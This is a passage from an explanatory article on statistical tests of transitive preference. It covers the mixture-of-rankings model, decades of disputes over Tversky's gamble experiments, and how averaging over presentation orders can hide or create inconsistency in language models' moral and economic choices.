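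*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) estimated how much of the space the polytope fills by drawing a million random points for each number of options. The first three rows below are from that paper. The fourth follows from He and Natenzon's count of the ways the probabilities can be ordered by size, and the last comes from a similar count.

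| Condition | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 75% | 38% | 12% |
| Mixture of rankings | 67% | 25% | 5% |
| Both of the above | 63% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | 50% | Under 10% | Under 0.7% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 25% | 0.8% | 0.002% |

With five options, the mixture model excludes 95% of all possible choice probabilities, more than weak stochastic transitivity does. This addresses a common worry that a theory with freely chosen characters and weights could fit anything. The economists Loomes and Sugden had called the model difficult to reject. With seven options, weak stochastic transitivity allows only 0.24% of choice probabilities, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of winners are rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues conjecture that beyond five options, the share allowed by the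 mixture model shrinks much faster than the share allowed by weak stochastic transitivity.

The shares measure how much each condition rules out if every set of probabilities is equally likely, not how likely a real model is to pass. A model that answers every question by coin toss has choice probabilities of 0.5 throughout and passes every test in the table, so passing is impressive only when the probabilities are some way from 0.5.

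### Six options and more

With five or fewer options, a mixture of rankings can produce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if every set of three options satisfies the triangle inequalities. Any choices among five or fewer options that satisfy moderate or strong stochastic transitivity therefore also fit a mixture, so passing those stricter tests can't show that there is only one character.

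With six options, the triangle inequalities are no longer enough. He and Natenzon give a counterexample adapted from de Souza (1983), simplified here. The options are A, B, C, a, b and c. Each capital letter always beats the two small letters that don't match it, so A always beats b and c. All other choices are even splits, including A against a.

Every set of three options here satisfies the triangle inequalities, but no mixture can produce these choices. Since B always beats a and A always beats b, a character that ranks a above A must have the order B, a, A, b, which puts B above b. By the same argument, it must rank C above c. Each character can therefore rank at most one small letter above its own capital, so across the mixture the probabilities of a over A, b over B, and c over C can total at most 1. The even splits make them total 1.5. In He and Natenzon's own version, these splits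 are slightly uneven, and the choices also satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity.

Excluding such cases requires further inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues report that a full description of the polytope needs 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

Working from the corners is far easier. To test a set of seven options, Wasson and colleagues list all 5,040 rankings and look for a weight for each. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and for each of the 21 pairs, the rankings that put x above y must have a total weight of p(xy). This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The choices fit a mixture if and only if such weights exist.

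Many different sets of weights usually fit the same choices, so a successful test shows that some set of consistent characters could have produced the choices, but it doesn't identify them. Whenever a solution exists, at least one solution uses no more than 22 of the 5,040 rankings. The limit is 22 because there are 21 pairs, plus the requirement that the weights add up to 1.

Listing every ranking soon becomes impossible as the number of options grows, since 20 options have about 2.4 billion billion rankings. In *A Non-Parametric Test of Stochastic Preferences*, Smeulders, Regenwetter and Spieksma start with a small selection instead. If no mixture of the selected rankings fits, their program searches for another ranking that would improve the fit, adds it, and tries again. It stops when a mixture fits or when no further ranking would help.

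They tested this on artificial data with 20 options. When the choice probabilities were random numbers, the program took about six seconds to show that no mixture fits. When the data came from a mixture of 20 rankings, finding a fitting mixture took 32 seconds on average, but with only five rankings it took about 21 minutes. A mixture of few rankings lies close to the surface of the polytope, where fewer combinations of rankings can reproduce it. This slow case matters most for a language model with a handful of characters.

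Chawla and colleagues' tasks have 50 options each, far more than these trials. That gives only 39,200 triangle inequalities, which are still easy to check. A single violation too large for sampling error to explain would rule out every mixture of rankings over the full list. If all the inequalities held, we still wouldn't know whether such a mixture could produce the choices.

Testing is much simpler if all the characters have single-peaked preferences, like the investors who differ only in their taste for risk. Smeulders and colleagues prove that a mixture of such characters can produce the observed choices exactly when the options can be placed on a line so that no option beats a nearer one more often than it beats a farther one on the same side. For example, a safe investment cannot beat a moderate one more often than it beats a risky one, because anyone who prefers safe to moderate has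 a favourite on the safe side of moderate and so also prefers safe to risky. This test works for any number of options and doesn't require listing the possible rankings.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

Papers on language models often describe these ideas in terms of random utility, but they use the term in different senses. In the broad sense, a random utility model draws utilities for all the options at once, from any joint distribution that avoids ties, and then picks the offered option with the highest utility. Each draw ranks the options, so the model is a mixture of rankings. Conversely, any ranking can be converted into utilities, for instance by giving each option one point for every option below it. Block and Marschak proved in 1960 that the two descriptions allow exactly the same choice probabilities. The economists He and Natenzon define random utility in this broad sense,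 as do Wasson and colleagues when they test what they call the general random utility model.

Smeulders and colleagues give an example of how broad this is. Jane always eats at the nearest of three restaurants. She sets out from home, the library or the gym with equal probability, and the restaurants' order by distance differs among these places so that her choices form Condorcet's cycle. Her utilities for the restaurants are random but not independent, because her starting point affects all three.

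In the narrow sense of "random utility", each option has a fixed score plus random noise, which is drawn anew for each choice, independently and from the same distribution for every option. Chawla and colleagues use the term this way. Other papers fall in between. Regenwetter and colleagues note that econometricians usually use the term for fixed utilities plus noise of a particular mathematical form, and find this a bit odd because the utilities themselves don't vary. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), a machine-learning paper on training models from ranked choices, also adds a random shock to a mean utility, but it allows the shocks to different options to be correlated. Independent, identically distributed shocks are a special case of its model.

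Chawla and colleagues reject random utility models and propose a mixture of rankings instead, but their mixture is itself a random utility model in the broad sense. When Wasson and colleagues reject random utility for a set of choices, they reject every mixture of rankings, including any that Chawla and colleagues could have proposed.

Even independent noise doesn't guarantee strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues say that all random utility models satisfy it, including Thurstone's, in which the noise follows a normal distribution. That is true if the noise has the same spread for every option. But Mazeika and colleagues, whom they cite as an example, fit a Thurstone model in which each option has its own mean and its own standard deviation. The probability of choosing x over y is then

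Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where μ is an option's mean utility, σ is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the utilities of A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The formula gives p(AB) = 0.566, p(BC) = 0.9998 and p(AC) = 0.630. The strong condition fails because it requires p(AC) to be at least 0.9998. The utilities of B and C vary so little that the 0.5 gap between their means decides nearly every choice between them, while A's utility varies so much that it often falls below both.

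Sorting the utilities after each draw gives the ranking ABC about 57% of the time, BCA about 37% and BAC about 6%. The same pairwise choices could therefore come from a single chooser who is unsure about A, or from three characters who all rank B above C but disagree about where A belongs.

A Thurstone model can't produce a majority cycle, even with unequal spreads or correlated noise. The option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so the majorities follow the order of the means. Mazeika and colleagues' model can fit some violations of strong stochastic transitivity, but if a language model's majorities really are cyclic, their model will mispredict at least one of them.

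That guarantee depends on the normal distribution. With other noise distributions, independent utilities can produce a cycle by themselves. Suppose A has a utility of 4 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, B always has 3, and C has 6 with probability 1/3 and 2 otherwise. Then A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3, but C beats A with probability 5/9. These are three of the four dice that the statistician Bradley Efron designed to beat one another in a cycle. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) traces the discovery that independent quantities can form such cycles to a 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła. Each of Efron's four dice beats the next with probability 2/3, the most that four independent utilities can achieve. A mixture of rankings can reach 3/4 because its utilities need not be independent.

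## What did research on people conclude about apparent intransitivity?

People who see the same two options many times don't always choose the same one, so psychologists had to pool repeated answers long before anyone tested a language model. They spent half a century arguing about the cycles that appeared in the pooled answers. In most of these experiments, most people's choices fit consistent rankings. Psychologists disagree about the remaining people, and about whether choice probabilities alone can identify them.

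### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles, not to measure how common they are. He began with a decision rule that generates them, the lexicographic semiorder. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the higher scorer, and otherwise the one with more experience. If three applicants score 120, 122 and 124, and experience decreases as scores rise, the employer picks 120 over 122 and 122 over 124, but 124 over 120.

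Tversky designed five gambles to encourage the same kind of rule. Gamble A paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the probability of winning by 1/24, so gamble E paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, and the better odds when they were far apart.

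Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices hinted at this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Participant 1 behaved much as predicted:

| Steps apart | Pairs | Share of choices for the bigger prize |
|---|---|---|
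| 1 | AB, BC, CD, DE | 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% |
| 2 | AC, BD, CE | 70%, 65%, 60% |
| 3 | AD, BE | 45%, 40% |
| 4 | AE | 15% |

These majorities put A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, but E over A. Six of the eight participants had majority cycles, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. He considered it the most general probabilistic version of transitivity, and thought that inconsistency alone could not explain violations of it. In interviews afterwards, the participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. But one described choosing by the prize when the gambles were close together and by the odds when they were not.

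A second experiment gave similar results. Tversky asked 36 students to choose between imaginary college applicants and again kept only those who showed the pattern, of whom there were 15. Their choices were intransitive for 30.7% of the sets of three applicants. The best-fitting probabilities that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%.

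### Condorcet's paradox in one person

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that violations of weak stochastic transitivity don't show that anyone has intransitive preferences. The condition concerns majorities, and Condorcet's paradox can arise within a single person whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next. Their example, much like Jane's choice of restaurant, is a professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest to that day's classroom, and whose choices together form a cycle.

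A second professor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. He looks more consistent because his majority choices rank A first, B second and C third. But his choices break the triangle inequality, so he can't be choosing by distance. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that only the second professor's rationality is in question.

They therefore tested the mixture model of transitive preference instead, which for five gambles amounts to checking 20 triangle inequalities.

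They also criticized the usual experiments for making participants choose even when they were indifferent. Near-ties easily produce false majority cycles in small samples. Forced choice also makes a failed test harder to interpret, because the person might have transitive preferences that include ties or gaps, which no strict ranking can represent.

### Eight students and six verdicts

Researchers have reanalysed the data from Tversky's eight participants several times and disagreed about how many violated transitivity. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found that Tversky had wrongly compared his test statistic with a chi-square distribution. That distribution is right for a hypothesis that fixes certain probabilities at exact values, but weak stochastic transitivity only sets limits on them. When the data break those limits, the best-fitting permitted probabilities lie on the boundary, and the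 statistic follows a different distribution. After the correction, only one participant's violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

Their own test of the triangle inequalities also rejected the mixture model for one participant, Participant 3. Participant 1's answers broke six of the 20 inequalities, with totals as high as 1.15 against a limit of 1. For example, p(AD) + p(DE) − p(AE) was 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 answers per pair, violations of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

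But a high p-value doesn't show that the mixture model is right. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that these gave strong evidence against the mixture model for three of Tversky's participants, including Participant 1. The two results are compatible. The significance test checks whether any mixture could plausibly have produced Participant 1's answers, and one at the very edge of the permitted region could. The Bayes factor averages over the whole region, where most mixtures predict quite different answers.

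| Analysis of Tversky's eight participants | Condition tested | Participants who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | Weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne | Weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | Weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | Weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | Triangle inequalities | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | Triangle inequalities | 3 |

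Twenty answers per pair are too few to establish whether people's preferences are transitive. Ranyard and colleagues point out that for five of the eight participants, a model that obeys weak stochastic transitivity and one that violates it both fit the answers well.

### How many data sets fit a mixture of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies. Of 107 data sets that combined the answers of many participants, 12 had choice proportions that broke the triangle inequalities, and only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. But these data sets show only that a population of consistent people could have given the answers, not that each person was consistent. Studies with many answers from each individual were rare. One found no significant violations among five people, while another found them in four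 of 12 gray jays.

The researchers ran their own version of Tversky's experiment with 18 students, who were not selected beforehand. There were three sets of five gambles, and each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair within a set. One set updated Tversky's prizes to between $22.40 and $28.00. In another, all the gambles had an expected value of $8.80, which made the choices harder. The third offered gift certificates for things like film rentals and coffee. Of the 54 resulting data sets, 52 showed no significant violation of the mixture model, and the other two both came from Participant 16.

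The test could have detected many other patterns. When the researchers simulated data from 1,000 sets of choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the region the mixture model permits, the test rejected the model 76.6% of the time. Most of those sets were probably well outside the region, though, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the test would detect mild violations. The simulation also left out intransitive preferences whose choice probabilities fall inside the region.

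The experiment also shows that counting cycles can mislead. The researchers grouped each student's answers into 20 rounds, with the first answers to the ten pairs in one round, the second answers in the next, and so on. They then counted the cyclic triples across all the rounds. Coin tossing would make 50 of the 200 triples in each data set cyclic on average. Participant 18 had 55 in the equal-value set, yet the mixture model fit those answers (p = 0.48). Participant 16 had only 29 and 46 in the two data sets that the model did not fit.

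Later analyses were less favourable to the mixture model. Ranyard and colleagues report strong Bayes factor evidence against the triangle inequalities for about a quarter of participants across four replications of Tversky's experiment. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober nevertheless concluded that almost everyone in their study was transitive, though in different ways. The proportion of people classed as transitive depends partly on how many probabilistic versions of transitivity a study accepts.

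Ranyard and colleagues favour models in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. In one of these models, the log-odds of choosing the bigger prize fall steadily as the gambles get further apart, much as Participant 1's choices shifted in the table. A person who chooses this way can produce a majority cycle without any change in rankings.

### Cyclic preferences can pass the test

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agreed that weak stochastic transitivity was a poor test, but thought the triangle inequality had the same flaw. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines an experiment that asks about three pairs of options in each of 100 blocks, once per pair. Here are two people who might take part:

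| Answers within one block | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking ABC | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking BCA | 34 | 0 |
| Ranking CAB | 33 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |
| **Share choosing A over B** | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| **Share choosing B over C** | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| **Share choosing C over A** | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Person 1 is consistent in every block and Person 2 in none, yet their choice proportions are almost identical. Both satisfy the triangle inequality.

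In the cube of choice probabilities, the two cyclic corners are opposite each other, and mixtures of the two cycles lie on the line between them. The middle third of that line lies within the region that mixtures of consistent rankings can produce. A person who follows one cycle between one-third and two-thirds of the time, and the reverse cycle otherwise, will therefore always pass the test.

Regenwetter and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a mixture of intransitive preferences. They argue for keeping their own model until someone finds a better one, because it is highly restrictive and still fits nearly all their data. That is a fair argument for using the model, but it doesn't help identify a particular person's preferences when both explanations fit.

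### Answers from one person are not independent

The statistical tests of the mixture model assume that a person's answers are independent and identically distributed. This means that earlier answers don't affect later ones, and that the probability of each choice stays the same throughout the experiment. Regenwetter and colleagues tried to ensure this by separating related choices with other gambles, but they didn't test whether it worked.

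Birnbaum tested whether the answers in their data were independent. If they were, a participant's fifth round should resemble the sixth no more than it resembles the twentieth. For 15 of the 18 participants, rounds further apart were less alike, which would happen by chance only about four times in 1,000. He suggests that people's preferences gradually change as they gain experience with the gambles. In a standard formula for how people weigh probabilities, a gradual change in one parameter can reverse the whole ranking of Tversky's gambles.

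He found a much larger departure from independence in data from 327 people who had made each choice twice. In one pair, 106 people took the riskier gamble the first time and 115 the second time. If the two answers were independent, about 37 people would have taken it both times, but 75 did. People differ in their tastes, so a person's first answer helps predict the second. This dependence undermines the tests on pooled groups, which treat every answer as an independent draw from the population.

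Choice proportions also discard information about which answers occurred together. In Tversky's labelling, Participant 4 in the new experiment chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over A 80%. These proportions add up to 3.35, above the maximum of 3 for any mixture of rankings, but the test on all five gambles gave a p-value of 0.09. Birnbaum looked at complete rounds and found this four-way cycle in 12 of the 20. If each answer came from an independently drawn ranking, the chance of the cycle in any one round would be at most (3/4)⁴, or 32%, and 12 or more cycles would occur less than 1% of the time. Birnbaum adds that the cycle may still be a coincidence, because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five.

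In a 2013 reply led by Cha, Regenwetter and several colleagues disputed the evidence against independence. According to Birnbaum's *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), one of their objections was that the true p-values of his tests were unknown. He answers that in their own simulations, a p-value of 0.05 from his method came out as 0.047, which makes the evidence slightly stronger.

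His newer experiment supports him. Twenty-two students answered the same questions in each of 30 short sessions, and he rejected independence for 18 of the students. They reversed 13.5% of their choices within a session but 18.1% between sessions.

### Separating errors from preferences

Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person's preferences, which may or may not be transitive, stay fixed during a short session but can change between sessions. It also assumes that people sometimes make errors when answering. The experimenter asks each question twice per session, so any disagreement between the two answers must be due to error.

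Suppose a person truly prefers A to B in a proportion p of sessions and makes an error on this question with probability e, which is less than 1/2. The person chooses A both times with probability

p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

The first term covers sessions in which the person prefers A and makes no mistakes, and the second covers sessions in which the person prefers B and makes two. The two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), whatever p is. If they disagree 18% of the time, the error rate e is 10%. Given e, the other answers determine p.

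With three options, the model has an error rate for each pair and a probability for each of the eight possible preference patterns, two of which are cycles. Answering all three questions twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers. The frequencies of these combinations are enough to estimate the error rates and probabilities, with 53 degrees of freedom left to test the model's fit.

The method easily distinguishes Person 1 from Person 2. Suppose both make errors 10% of the time. Person 2 gives the more common cycle twice in about 35% of sessions, usually by making no errors in six choices. Person 1 does so in about 0.7% of sessions, because each of Person 1's rankings disagrees with that cycle on one pair. Person 1 therefore has to make an error on that pair both times and no errors on the others.

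Errors can also make the triangle inequality fail for someone whose true preferences are transitive. Birnbaum gives the example of a person who always prefers X to Y to Z and makes errors 10% of the time on the first two pairs but 30% of the time on X against Z. The probabilities of choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1, over the limit of 2. So the test can reject a transitive person as well as accept an intransitive one.

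Regenwetter and colleagues left errors out of their model and noted that adding them would only reduce the number of significant violations. This is true and supports their claim that their data contain little evidence against transitivity, but adding errors would not help the test detect cyclic preferences that already pass it.

### What Birnbaum found

At first, he also found little intransitivity with his method. Most of the 327 people seemed to have one transitive ranking, and for one set of three gambles, an estimated 1% had truly cyclic preferences. In 2011, Birnbaum agreed with his opponents that there was very little evidence for the kind of intransitivity Tversky had reported.

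He also rejected Tversky's explanation for it, the lexicographic semiorder, in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. Someone who does this should ignore any attribute that is the same in both gambles. In one test, one gamble paid $4.25 or $3.25 and the other paid $7.25 or $1.25. When each had a 5% chance of its larger prize, an estimated 95% of people preferred the first gamble. When that chance rose to 95% in both, only 7% did, although a lexicographic semiorder predicts no change.

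A different set of gambles produced more cycles. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) examined the choices of 100 people who answered every question twice. In one set of three gambles, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5, with each prize equally likely. As with Efron's dice, X probably beats Y, Y probably beats Z, and Z probably beats X, so anyone who always picks the likelier winner will choose in a cycle.

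Nobody gave that cycle twice, but 26 people gave the reverse cycle twice. The model estimated that 51% of participants had this reverse preference, but it fit their answers poorly, perhaps because they had to rank the gambles between the two rounds. After the ranking, 33 people dropped the cycle and 13 took it up. In two other sets, where the model fit well, its estimates were 34% and 38%. The average estimate over all 11 sets was 18%.

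Birnbaum's 30-session experiment used four of these sets to test whether a few people were always intransitive or many people were intransitive sometimes. For 20 of the 22 students, the most common preference pattern was transitive, but seven showed significant intransitivity at least part of the time. About 14% of all estimated preference patterns were cycles.

The most telling case is a student labelled S20. In the last eight sessions, S20 chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X every time, twice per session, in all four sets. Before that, S20's answers had been mostly transitive. Over all 30 sessions, the probabilities of these three choices added up to between 1.52 and 1.78, well within the limits of the triangle inequality, and in three of the four sets the majority choices also formed a ranking. Someone who saw only these pooled figures would have called S20 transitive. The true-and-error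 model didn't fit S20's data well either, but 64 identical cycles in a row are hard to explain as errors.

### Which parts carry over to language models

When researchers ask a language model each question in a fresh conversation, Birnbaum's objection about independence mostly doesn't apply. The model can't remember its earlier answers, and its weights don't change, so repeated answers to the same prompt are independent draws with the same probabilities. Pooling answers across different wordings can bring the problem back. If a model tends to follow one ranking under one wording and a different ranking under another, answers to the same wording will resemble each other, just as a person's answers within a session do.

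Much of the statistical dispute also disappears when token probabilities are available. If Participant 1 had been a language model and the table's figures had been exact probabilities, a total of 1.15 would have ruled out every mixture of consistent rankings without a significance test.

The objection that cyclic preferences can pass the triangle inequality still applies. Birnbaum answers it with a method that needs a preference to stay fixed over several answers, as a person's does in a short session. Fresh conversations remove that stability. If a language model effectively draws a new character for every question, the probability of any pattern of answers is the product of the separate choice probabilities. The patterns then contain no information beyond those probabilities, however many answers the researcher collects.

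The true-and-error model would give a misleading result if it were used on such data. With Condorcet's three characters weighted equally, each pair of options has a 2/3 majority, and two answers to the same question disagree 4/9 of the time. The true-and-error model would treat all this disagreement as error, calculate an error rate of 1/3, and attribute the answers to a single chooser with a truly cyclic preference, even though all three characters are consistent. To avoid this, a researcher would have to ask several questions in one conversation, where the language model's earlier answers can influence the later ones.

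## Can averaging make inconsistent choices look consistent?

Yes, and in the simplest case the averaged choices pass all the usual tests of consistency. Suppose a model answers as one of two characters, each half the time. One always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other always makes the opposite choices. Neither character's choices fit a ranking, but the pooled probability for every pair is 1/2. These probabilities satisfy weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. They also fit a Bradley–Terry model in which all three options have the same score.

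A model that always picks whichever option comes first looks indifferent when its choices are averaged over both presentation orders, because each option is chosen half the time. If the researcher lists A before B, B before C and A before C, the model's choices always fit the ranking ABC. When the researcher swaps the options in every pair, its choices always fit CBA. If the first layout had put C before A, the model would have chosen A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle, and swapping the options would have reversed it.

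Averaging can also make a chooser with no ranking look like Condorcet's three characters. Suppose a chooser follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A one time in three and otherwise tosses a coin. It picks A over B with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, and likewise B over C and C over A. Three equally weighted characters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce the same probabilities, so both sources pass the mixture test, and no amount of data with one question per conversation can tell them apart. Conversations that asked about all three pairs could, if the chooser either followed the cycle or tossed coins throughout each conversation, and a single character answered throughout. Half of the chooser's conversations would then contain a cycle, and none of the characters' would.

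The majorities in that example still form a cycle, so a test of weak stochastic transitivity would detect it. Birnbaum gives a case that passes this test too. A third of a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, another third has the reverse cycle, and the last third ranks A first, B second and C third. Across the whole group, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 2/3. These probabilities satisfy weak and strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, although two-thirds of the people have cyclic preferences.

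### How much inconsistency an average can hide

The choice probabilities do put a ceiling on the share of cyclic choosers. Take the three probabilities around the circle, p(AB), p(BC) and p(CA). Anyone who follows the cycle in that direction adds to all three, so their share cannot exceed the smallest of them. Anyone who follows the reverse cycle adds to none, so their share cannot exceed 1 minus the largest. Together, the two groups can make up at most

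1 − (largest − smallest),

and the data are always compatible with a share that high. In Birnbaum's example the probabilities are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so the ceiling is 2/3, which is exactly the share he assumed. If a pool follows the ranking ABC with probability 0.9 on every pair, the figures are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and at most 20% of the choosers can be cyclic. If every probability is 1/2, all of them can be.

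Economists have a similar result for choices from larger menus. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, imagine diners offered chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Half rank chicken first, half rank steak first, and nobody wants frogs' legs. A population in which no one has a stable ranking could produce the same totals, if half its members chose chicken over steak but switched to steak when frogs' legs were also on the menu, and the other half did the opposite. This works because the first population splits evenly. If it split 51% to 49%, any population with the same totals would have to include at least 2% consistent diners. Caliari and Petri prove that a wholly inconsistent population can produce the same totals as a consistent one only if the consistent people's preferences are sufficiently uncorrelated. They trace the basic idea to Gary Becker, who pointed out in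 1962 that erratic consumers can add up to a well-behaved market.

### Why the two main tests respond differently to averaging

If two sets of choice probabilities each come from a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because averaging the two mixtures' weights on each ranking gives a mixture that produces it. The set of choice probabilities that the mixture model allows is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the average of any points in it. So if every separate set of answers fits the model, the pooled answers also fit. But the pooled answers can fit even when none of the separate sets do, as with the two opposite cycles.

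The set that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity is not convex, so averaging can either create or destroy a ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example with probabilities in the order p(AB), p(BC), p(AC):

| | p(AB) | p(BC) | p(AC) | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Ranking ABC |
| Second set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Ranking BCA |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

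The same average also hides a failure of the mixture test. The second set breaks the triangle inequality, since 0.2 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, but the average satisfies it with a total of 0.85. A researcher who tested only the average would find a cycle that neither set contains and miss that no mixture of rankings could have produced the second set.

### Does a position habit mean indifference?

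Many studies average over both presentation orders. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. So it always answered "A" only at the intermediate sum, where a chooser might well be indifferent. They also found that averaging over orders improved their utility model's predictions of held-out choices. This is weaker evidence, because a utility model cannot represent position, so removing a position effect should improve its predictions whatever the effect means.

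Other studies also found that position matters most when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Most of the models strongly favoured one position when the portfolios were identical. But after a correction for position, all 12 preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave models questions with 20 possible answers and shuffled the answers. In over 90% of the cases where a model's choice changed, at least one of the two choices was among the three answers it favoured most when it judged each answer separately.

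However, averaging can make a model look indifferent between two close options when it prefers one. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three models which of two colours was better for a child's room, using colours at four quality levels. At temperature zero, each model chose the option in the same position at least 98% of the time at every level, so averaging over orders would have suggested indifference in all 12 combinations of model and quality level. At temperature 1, where answers vary more, eight of the 12 showed a significant preference between colours, which the position effect had overridden at temperature zero.

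Averaging also makes real preferences look weaker. Suppose a model favours A over B with odds of 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73, but position multiplies the odds of whichever option comes first by 55. The model then picks A with probability 0.99 when A comes first and 0.05 when A comes second. The average is 0.52, so the model looks nearly indifferent. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by averaging the log-odds from the two orders, which cancels the position effect and recovers the 0.73. Their method requires token probabilities or many answers, and it assumes the position effect on the log-odds is the same in both orders.

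Averaging probabilities over orders always gives the same majority relation as the log-odds, but it can change the result of the mixture test. Suppose a model favours A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.88 each. The total is 2.64, above the limit of 2 for any mixture of rankings. If the model has the same position effect as before, the average over orders is about 0.56 for each choice. The total falls to about 1.67, so a strong cycle passes the test.

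Position effects of this size do occur. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs of an experiment in which language models chose between texts, some of them written by models. The share of items decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues measured what averaging does to a model's moral choices. They grouped their stories into six "severity blocks". In the most severe block, one story has a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (a breach of physical care), and another has an American ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (a breach of loyalty). For each block and each of two presentation orders, the researchers had a set of 21 choice probabilities, one for each pair of principles. This made 12 sets for each of the five models, or 60 in all.

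They first applied three tests to each set separately. A set passes the first test if a single ranking matches the majority choice in every pair. It passes the second, stricter test if the option that a single ranking places higher has at least 90% probability in every pair. It passes the third if some mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities.

| Model | One ranking at the 1/2 level | One ranking at the 0.9 level | Mixture of rankings | Average of all 12 sets |
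|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 | One ranking at 1/2; fits a mixture |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | One ranking at 1/2; fits a mixture |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | One ranking at 1/2; fits a mixture |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | One ranking at 1/2; fits a mixture |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | Neither |
| **All five** | **36 of 60** | **8** | **13** | |

Gemini is the clearest case of averaging hiding inconsistency. None of its 12 sets fits a mixture of rankings, but their average does. All four models that passed after averaging placed physical care first and loyalty last, and they differed little on the principles in between. Wasson and colleagues call this apparent agreement an aggregation artifact. One of them, working with other colleagues, had applied the term in 2016 to reported violations of rationality in people.

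Averaging had the opposite effect on Llama 4. Its separate sets each contained between zero and five cyclic triples out of 35, but the average contained 11, more than the nine or so that coin tosses would produce. GPT-5.2 also did worse after averaging, failing the 0.9 test that it had passed in half of its sets.

Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the triples that violated it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block. Only two of the other four, both from GPT-5.2, had the same full ranking in both orders. In the remaining two, one from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek, the model failed to rank authority, emotional care and loyalty in either order. Presentation order can't explain that failure, which disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the blocks.

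In the block with the most severe reversal, Grok's ranking in one order was nearly the reverse of its ranking in the other. In 20 of the 21 pairs, it favoured the same position in both orders. Llama 4 and Gemini each did the same in the fifth block.

### What failing the mixture test means here

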